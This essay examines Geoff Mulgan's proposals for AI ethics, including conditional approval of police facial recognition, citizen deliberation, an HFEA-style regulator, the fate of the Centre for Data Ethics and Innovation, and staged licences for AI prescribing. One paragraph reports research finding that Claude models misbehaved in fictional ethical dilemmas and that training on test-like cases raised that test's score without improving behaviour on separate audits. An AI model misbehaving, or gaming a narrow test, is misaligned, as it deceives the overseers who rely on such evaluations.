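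A trigger would have set the comparison and the required fall before the trial began. Instead, the Met announced in June that it would extend the cameras to the West End and Soho by the end of the year, although the campaign group Big Brother Watch wanted it to wait for Parliament to legislate. On 25 November, MPs opened an inquiry into whether new police technologies deliver the intended benefits (Home Affairs Committee, *New inquiry*, 2026).

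Nobody has decided who would set a trigger. William Webster, the official who oversees police use of biometrics and surveillance cameras, welcomed the government's plan in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). But he asked who would decide whether individual uses work and are acceptable, and whether the new watchdog would have enough resources. The bill had not yet gone before Parliament when he wrote on 17 November.

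The police have an interest in keeping the technology, and the Home Office has just paid to triple the number of camera vans, so neither is well placed to judge. PROBabLE Futures (2026), a research project on AI in law enforcement, proposes giving the regulator a permanent public advisory function, which comes closest to what Mulgan had in mind. A House of Lords committee had earlier wanted a national body to certify each tool before any force could use it, according to Legal Futures' *Peers call for national body to regulate use of AI*. Certification would put the burden of proof on the police from the start, while a trigger would let them begin using a tool and have the results checked afterwards.

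It also matters who the conditions apply to. The government wants its framework to cover other public bodies as well as the police, but shops would have a separate code. In *Two cameras, two rules*, Page argues that police and private users should meet consistent standards in public spaces. Scotland has taken the steps in a different order from England and Wales. Its government intends to make sure that police use is lawful before deployments begin, according to Computer Weekly's *Scottish minister clarifies police facial-recognition approach* (2026).

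Any set of conditions that permits live facial recognition overrules the people who want to be able to refuse it, however carefully it is worded. In the 2019 survey, 46% thought the public should be able to consent to facial recognition or opt out of it, and 28% disagreed. Among respondents from ethnic minorities, 56% wanted that choice. Live scanning can't easily offer it, because the software has to scan a face before it can tell whose it is.

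### What deliberation adds, and whether policy followed

Mulgan drew his evidence for conditions from Nesta's own experience, but other organisations have run similar exercises. For the Royal Society's *Machine learning*, the polling company Ipsos MORI surveyed just under 1,000 people in 2016 and held discussions lasting from several hours to two days in Birmingham, Huddersfield, London and Oxford. Participants questioned members of the Society's expert group and worked through case studies in fields such as health, policing and finance.

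Only 9% of those surveyed had heard the term "machine learning". In the discussions, people's views depended on the application, who was developing it and who would benefit, and they were almost uniformly positive about using it to help doctors. This fits Mulgan's claim that people judge particular uses better than they judge AI in general. But the Society also reports a broad range of views, including conflicting ones on the same question, so the discussions didn't produce anything like an agreed set of conditions.

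The OneLondon Citizens' Summit dealt with health data, as did Mulgan's own example. About 100 Londoners met over four days in early 2020 to discuss how health and care organisations should use patients' records for treatment and research. They attached conditions to their support, much as Mulgan would have predicted. But their conclusions were recommendations, and the health service kept the power to decide.

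In the same year the Ada Lovelace Institute set up the Citizens' Biometrics Council, with 60 hours of workshops on facial recognition and similar technologies. Its 50 members considered "What is or isn't OK" in the use of biometrics, according to the institute's *Listening to the public*. They asked for stronger legislation, an independent oversight body and minimum standards, which are parts of y and z in Mulgan's terms.

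The Council had some influence on the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Listening to the Public* (2023), the ICO acknowledged that members' views had helped it frame its guidance on biometrics. Biometric Update reported that when 30 members met again in late 2022 to discuss the ICO's proposals, they thought the regulator had made significant progress, but they doubted that enforcement would be effective and suggested new laws.

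The government's planned law resembles what the Council wanted, but it comes more than five years later, and the Council deserves little of the credit. The Court of Appeal had found the existing rules inadequate in 2020, before the Council published its recommendations in 2021. In the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), ministers cite their own consultation, a survey of 3,920 adults and a public dialogue with under-represented groups. Deliberation was therefore one of several inputs to the policy, and officials chose what to take from it.

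It is also unclear how much of the nuance comes from deliberation. In the 2019 survey, 46% of respondents had never heard of facial recognition being in use or knew nothing about it, yet the public's answers varied sharply with the purpose and the safeguards. Mulgan may be crediting discussion with an effect that comes largely from asking about a specific use. Discussion probably adds something else, because participants can write their own conditions rather than only accept or reject a pollster's.

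Asking about conditions also reveals disagreements that a single question about support would hide. POST, Parliament's science and technology research office, reports 2025 Home Office research finding that 64% of the public supported police use of facial recognition and 11% opposed it. But University of Reading surveys found that trust in the police to use it responsibly fell from 63% in 2020 to about 55% in 2026, while support for using it in criminal investigations stayed at around 90%. People have become more worried about how the police will behave, which concerns y and z, but have not changed their minds about x.

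Companies could co-opt deliberation too, as Mulgan says they co-opted ethicists. In *Artificial Intelligence: Real Public Engagement*, the RSA, a British charity, planned a citizens' jury on automated decisions. Google DeepMind's ethics programme supported the work. There is no sign that the company steered the project, but whoever pays for a jury may influence which question it considers, and a jury asked how to use a system may never discuss whether to build it.

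### The principlists' objection

The American ethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress developed principlism. In *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, first published in 1979, they treat each principle as binding unless a weightier one overrides it in the case at hand. They never claimed that answers follow from principles by deduction, so Mulgan's deductive ethicist looks like a caricature of them.

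Conditions also need principles to justify them. The software has to delete the faces of passers-by because they have a claim to privacy, and testers have to look for racial bias because people deserve equal treatment. A group that cared about neither privacy nor equal treatment would have no reason to demand these conditions. The Bridges judges drew their requirements from a general right to private life and a general duty to consider equality. In *Commissioner's response to the live facial recognition consultation*, Webster (2026) asks for regulation that puts principles such as necessity into practice, which assumes that the principles come first.

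I would call this objection right about the philosophy.

However, many of the 2019 codes only listed principles, so Mulgan's criticism applied to them, even if no principlist would have defended stopping there. Principlism also gives him only part of what he wants. Doctors who specify a principle for a type of case end up with constraints, the y of a string. The method does not require them to name an overseer or say when they will reconsider, and these are the two parts Mulgan adds.

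### Do cultural differences shrink?

Mulgan's guess that people from different cultures would disagree less over specific cases is harder to assess. The largest relevant study is *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), in which Awad and colleagues collected 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories about whom a driverless car should spare. The cases were very specific, but answers still differed between cultures. The preference for sparing the young over the old was much weaker in a group of countries that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia than elsewhere.

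This counts against the idea that specific cases are enough to produce agreement. It doesn't refute Mulgan, because the participants answered online without discussion, and the cases were the trolley problems he considers unreal. A fair test would be to present the same practical case to groups in several countries and compare the conditions they set before and after discussing it.

They might well agree on the constraints and still disagree about the overseer. People who accept facial recognition under an independent watchdog may reject it where the watchdog answers to the police, and that difference comes more from their institutions than from Confucian or Western values. The gap within Britain over consent may have a similar explanation, since facial recognition has tended to make more mistakes with people from ethnic minorities, who therefore have more to lose.

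### Ethics as computer code

The title of Mulgan's essay also refers to code in the sense of software, and he returned to this in his interview with the Carnegie Council. He said a great dilemma of the coming years is whether ethics can become "something like an algorithm". He said many people in AI think of ethics as a set of rules that a computer could apply to produce the ethical answer, but he has found it fuzzier and more dependent on context. He wants leaders who can explain how they combined evidence, ethics and politics to reach a judgement, and who then answer for it.

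AI companies can't rely on case-by-case review alone, because their models already act in situations that nobody has reviewed in advance. Anthropic trains its model Claude partly on a document it calls a constitution, which sets out how Claude should act and why. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues compared several kinds of training on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut the model's own misbehaviour to about zero on one test of fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the score on that test, but not on separate audits.

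The last result counts against building up ethics from cases alone. A model that had practised on similar cases did better on those cases but didn't behave better in general. The constitution, the approach Mulgan liked less, proved useful. But the results don't support a bare list of principles either, because the constitution includes reasons. Advising people on dilemmas is also close to what Mulgan meant when he called ethics a habit or muscle. Case law depends on reasons too, because a later judge needs them to decide whether a precedent applies. The experiments therefore weaken his contrast between cases and constitutions more than they weaken his preference for reasoning over rules.

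This kind of training has limits. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Better training also would not give Mulgan the accountability he asked for, because a company or public body would still have to answer for what the model does.

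## The institutions he proposed: from a Machine Intelligence Commission to conditional licences

Three years before his essay on codes, Mulgan's *A machine intelligence commission for the UK* proposed a public body that could "interrogate, inspect and influence" the development of algorithms, machine learning and uses of big data. He complained that it was "currently no-one's job to work out what needs to be done".

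Mulgan's Machine Intelligence Commission would have had powers similar to those of the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, according to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016). The Royal Commission, which the government closed in 2011, could call witnesses, examine documents and visit sites, but could only advise. On that model, Mulgan's commission could have made a mortgage lender explain its scoring software and then published what it found, but couldn't have ordered the lender to stop using it. Nesta wrote that the commission would have "some formal powers of investigation and action", but the comparison suggests that its powers would have been mainly investigative.

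Mulgan wanted inspection to come first because he thought public trust depended on it, and that new technologies would not deliver their full benefits without trust. He contrasted fertility treatment, where institutions had earned trust, with genetically modified crops and personal health data, where distrust had held back progress. Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, made a similar argument when he told the MPs that people trust airlines partly because they know the industry is highly regulated and that investigators look into accidents thoroughly.

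The word "informed" matters in Mulgan's phrase "informed public trust", because inspection helps people trust the systems that deserve it, which may not raise trust overall. If an inspector finds bias in a hiring tool, people will rightly trust that tool less. A company that only wants to reassure its customers can do so more cheaply by publishing a code.

Mulgan had asked for a body to look inside AI systems. The MPs noted his proposal but recommended something weaker, a standing Commission on AI at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science. They thought it was too soon for sector-wide rules, so the commission's main job would have been "establishing principles", adding another list to those that already existed. It would also have advised ministers on regulation.

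### The fertility regulator

Mulgan's favourite model is the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which has regulated fertility treatment and embryo research in Britain since 1991. It followed a long public argument about in vitro fertilisation, an inquiry led by the philosopher Mary Warnock and an act of Parliament in 1990. Clinics need a licence from the HFEA to create embryos, and researchers need one to study them. The HFEA inspects licence holders and can attach conditions to a licence or withdraw it. It decides separately for each patient whether to allow mitochondrial donation, which uses another woman's egg to avoid passing on an inherited disease.

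In the Carnegie Council interview, Mulgan attributed the HFEA's success to its real power over what was lawful and what scientists could try, and to its duty to explain its reasoning to the public as it went along. He thinks this kept public confidence while allowing constant experiment, whereas some other countries banned stem cell research. He asked why nobody had built anything like it for the internet or AI.

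One success can't show which of these features mattered, and the HFEA had advantages that an AI regulator would lack. It oversees a limited number of clinics and laboratories, and an embryo in a dish is fairly easy to define, while AI runs inside a vast number of ordinary programs. Parliament had also answered one of the hardest questions by banning research on embryos more than 14 days old. Mulgan doesn't mention that the HFEA could be flexible about other things partly because that limit was fixed.

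### The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation

In July 2018 Nesta announced that the government was implementing its proposal through the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. This gave the government too much credit, because the Centre resembled the commission that the MPs had recommended more than the one Mulgan had designed.

| | Machine Intelligence Commission (proposed) | HFEA | Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation |
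|---|---|---|---|
| Main task | Inspect and influence the development of algorithms | License clinics and embryo research | Advise ministers and organisations that use AI |
| Can it demand information? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can it forbid anything? | Probably not | Yes | No |
| Legal basis | Some formal powers | Act of Parliament | None of its own |
| Independence | A new public institution | Separate from government, with many lay members | An advisory board, but inside a government department |

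The Centre's first chair, Roger Taylor, told a UK parliamentary committee that its remit included pointing out gaps in regulation and advising on changes to the law. He also said that much work had already gone into the principles and that the job now was to ask what they meant in practice, which seems consistent with Mulgan's view.

The Centre did some of that job. Taylor (2021), in *Reflections from Roger Taylor*, lists major reports on algorithmic bias and on microtargeting, which means aiming messages at narrow groups of people. Computer Weekly also lists a November 2021 standard that public bodies can use to publish details of their algorithms, and a June 2023 collection of methods for checking AI systems. But the Centre couldn't make anyone use these. In his foreword to the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Two year review* (2021), Taylor wrote that Britain would still "need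 to develop effective governance".

Ministers said in 2018 that they meant to put the Centre on a statutory footing, but they never did. The government closed the Centre's advisory board on 9 September 2023 and, The Record reported, made no public announcement. Seventeen days later, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation published a blog post, *Championing responsible innovation* (2023), thanking the board for its "important role". The board, which had worked on present uses of AI, closed two months before Rishi Sunak's international summit on AI safety. By February 2024 the Centre was an ordinary part of the science department, and that month the government renamed it the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, dropping "ethics" from its name.

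By contrast, when ministers planned in 2010 to abolish the HFEA and give its work to other regulators, they had to consult and would have needed to change the law. They eventually dropped the plan. Parliament has abolished many statutory bodies, but a statute does prevent a minister from closing one quietly.

In *Designing new public institutions for the UK in the 2020s and beyond* (2024), Mulgan suspects that so many recent British institutions proved flimsy because governments set up too many of them to appear active, and copied standard forms that didn't suit the task. He tentatively concludes that institutions that last combine a moral purpose, a reputation for competence and strong relationships with the public or with experts. He doesn't discuss the Centre, but it fits his diagnosis fairly well, because it had a purpose and some competence, but few members of the public would have noticed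 its absence.

Britain did create an institution for AI ethics, but it changed little because it had no powers and no independent existence. Organisations could ignore its advice, just as they could ignore the codes. Mulgan's view that institutions are what is missing therefore needs qualifying.

### Proposals for an AI regulator in 2026

British governments have mostly preferred to leave AI to existing regulators. In *Algorithms, regulation and governance readiness*, Andrews describes how a House of Lords committee chose this course over AI-specific rules in 2018, while warning that it could add substantially to the regulators' work. The regulators' readiness varied widely. The Financial Conduct Authority had years of experience with trading algorithms, but Ofcom, the communications regulator, told MPs it had no direct role in overseeing how companies used algorithms.

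In 2024 Labour promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful AI models. It had introduced no such law by 4 June 2026, when peers asked why in a debate (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The minister, Baroness Lloyd, said that most AI should be regulated at the point of use, by regulators who understand their own sectors. The government had written to 19 regulators in January to ask how they would enable safe innovation.

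Lord Holmes, who called the debate, wanted a law covering all sectors. He asked what happens in a field with no competent regulator, and described job applicants who don't know that AI has rejected them and would have little redress if they did. Lord Thomas, a former Lord Chief Justice, wanted a single set of principles and preferably a single regulator. Baroness Harding asked for a new Warnock commission, as research institutes at Oxford and Cambridge had done in 2016. Others thought that one regulator could never cover everything from defence to education. Outside Parliament, Policy Connect's *An Ethical AI Future* proposes a central statutory body to coordinate the existing regulators and fill the gaps between them. This seems the most practical design, because it keeps the sector regulators' expertise and makes one body responsible for the work that Mulgan said had been left to no one.

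The AI Security Institute is now closer to Mulgan's commission than the Centre ever was. It has tested more than 30 models, and Lloyd said that Anthropic and OpenAI had strengthened their safeguards as a result. The institute therefore inspects and influences, but only for the most advanced models and with access that the companies choose to give. It is a unit of the science department, as the Centre was. Lord Tarassenko pointed out that a future government could repurpose it or shut it down overnight, and drafted a bill to make it an independent statutory body. The bill failed to win a place in the ballot that gives backbenchers time for their own legislation.

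Mulgan also wanted new institutions for data, and in a piece for Nesta he called their absence a "sinkhole". Nesta's *The new ecosystem of trust* proposed data trusts, bodies that would look after data on the public's behalf. They were meant to stop organisations misusing personal data while also getting them to combine it where that would help everyone. In a 2018 Nesta poll, 73% of people said they would share their data to improve public services if there was a simple and secure way to do it. A health data trust, for example, would decide who could link patient records with genetic information, and a named person would explain its decisions in the media. The government put money into a trial on wildlife conservation, but Nesta admitted that the private data trusts of the previous decade had never grown large. In the UK Parliament's *Algorithms in decision-making* (2018), MPs made the simpler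 request that the government bargain harder when companies wanted public data.

### Anticipatory regulation

Mulgan's later proposals go beyond inspection. In the Carnegie Council interview he described the usual approach since the 1990s: a regulator gives companies certainty through a few simple principles, intervenes little and revises the rules perhaps every 20 years. He thinks this fails when nobody knows what will be on the market in two years. Under anticipatory regulation, a powerful regulator would instead grant a temporary licence with conditions, in effect a legally binding version of his ethical strings. It would collect data on what happened and review the licence after, say, a year. It could also test a product in a simulation or a limited area first.

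A regulator that issues temporary licences can set conditions before anyone is hurt. This avoids one weakness of building up ethics like case law. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, told MPs in 2016 that courts develop the law only "after the event when something untoward has already happened".

It also connects to Mulgan's fifth claim in the 2019 essay, that ethics should attend to outcomes. He expects legislators to tell regulators which outcomes to achieve and leave them free to work out the rules, because a legislature can't predict the technologies. In Nesta's *Intelligence as an outcome not an input*, he had similarly argued that engineers tend to start with a tool and look for problems it might solve, when they should start with a need, such as better cancer care, and ask what mix of people and machines would meet it. He argues that machines are good at prediction from large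 datasets but poor at detecting when the categories no longer fit.

His main historical example is again the car. As engines and brakes improved, societies also introduced speed limits, road markings and driving lessons, came to disapprove of drunk drivers, and built new suburbs and supermarkets. Many institutions with different aims took part, so no single idea of safety ever governed the car, and he expects the same to be true of AI.

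The example of the car supports Mulgan's point about variety, but it also shows how slowly rules can adapt. Cars reached British roads in the 1890s, but driving tests became compulsory only in 1935, the legal alcohol limit arrived in 1967, and drivers did not have to wear seat belts until 1983. The rules changed largely in response to deaths. Anticipatory regulation is an attempt to learn faster, so the history of the car shows why it might be needed but is not evidence that it works.

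Outcomes are also harder to specify than Mulgan suggests. He blames Facebook for increasing clicks in ways that damaged democracy, but Facebook was pursuing a measurable outcome very well. A regulator told only to reduce waiting times could make a similar mistake. Somebody has to choose several outcomes and decide how much of one to give up for another. Mulgan himself says such choices are political, so they belong to Parliament.

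### A conditional licence for AI prescriptions

Medical prescriptions show how a conditional licence might work, although the example is not Mulgan's. Suppose a state let a company's AI system issue new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. The system could choose only from a short list of topical treatments, and supervision would loosen in stages.

| Patients | What a physician does |
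|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before it takes effect |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews the decisions afterwards |
| After 500 | Checks a sample each week |

Under such a licence, the state could start with a rarely dangerous condition and treatments with limited side effects, and keep a doctor in charge while there was least evidence. Nobody would have to decide whether AI should prescribe medicines in general. A principle such as "ensure human oversight" would fit all three stages equally well, so the company couldn't use it to decide when to move from one to the next.

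These stages depend on the number of patients, but that number means little unless somebody also sets an acceptable rate of mistakes. If the physician finds no serious mistakes, a standard statistical rule puts the upper limit for the true rate at roughly 3 divided by the number of patients, with 95% confidence. That limit is 3% after 100 patients and 0.6% after 500. A limit of 0.6% may be good enough for acne cream, but it would be alarming for a blood thinner, so riskier drugs would need more patients at each stage.

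A fuller version of Mulgan's licence would also require follow-up with patients. A physician who reviews a prescription can judge whether it was reasonable, but learns whether the patient's skin improved only if somebody asks. The stages in the table only move towards less supervision, so the licence would also need to state in advance what would return the system to an earlier stage, such as two serious errors in a month.

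### Capture, money and certainty

A regulator that reviews a licence every year deals with the same company repeatedly and relies on it for much of the data, which gives the company many chances to shape the regulator's thinking. Andrews uses the term "information subsidy" for companies' practice of supplying officials with cheap information that serves the companies' own interests. He notes that Facebook presented at a private introductory seminar on algorithms for the MPs investigating the subject. Fixed rules are open to lobbying too, but mainly while legislators are writing them.

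Mulgan answers in his 2024 paper that an institution needs others around it to challenge it. Smakman and Davies (2024), in *New rules?*, reach a similar conclusion from British regulation of medicines, finance and carbon emissions. They also find that giving a regulator a second duty to promote innovation or competitiveness can compromise safety without much benefit to the public. This complicates Mulgan's praise of the HFEA as both ethical and in favour of innovation. The HFEA may have managed both because its job was to decide what to allow, not to make the fertility industry grow.

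Funding is probably the more immediate problem. Temporary licences need staff who can interpret the data and are willing to end a licence, and Smakman and Davies found that some sectors had not monitored products very effectively once they were on sale. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulate to innovate* (2021) supported more experiments by regulators but asked for more funding for them. A regulator without the staff for its yearly reviews will tend to renew every licence without examining it properly, which makes temporary licences permanent in practice.

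This problem is worse for small countries. Mulgan's proposed Global AI Observatory would help them by keeping shared registers of influential algorithms and dangerous incidents, as airlines do, and by drafting laws for governments to adapt. It would have no power to license or punish, though he thought such powers might come later.

Flexible permissions also give everyone less certainty. A company may hesitate to build a service it could lose in a year, and large companies can bear that risk more easily than small ones. Mulgan would reply that fixed rules offer little real certainty if the technology makes them obsolete. That is a fair answer to companies but a weaker one to patients or job applicants, who need to know their rights and be able to enforce them in court.

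The British government's Regulating for Growth Bill shows how flexibility can weaken protections. It would let companies test products under relaxed rules, in what regulators call a sandbox. Lord Clement-Jones warned in the June debate that, according to the government's briefing notes, a successful pilot could lead ministers to disapply a law permanently. Such pilots can reduce protections but cannot add to them. The HFEA's example suggests a better arrangement, in which Parliament sets limits that no licence can override and the regulator adjusts the conditions within them.
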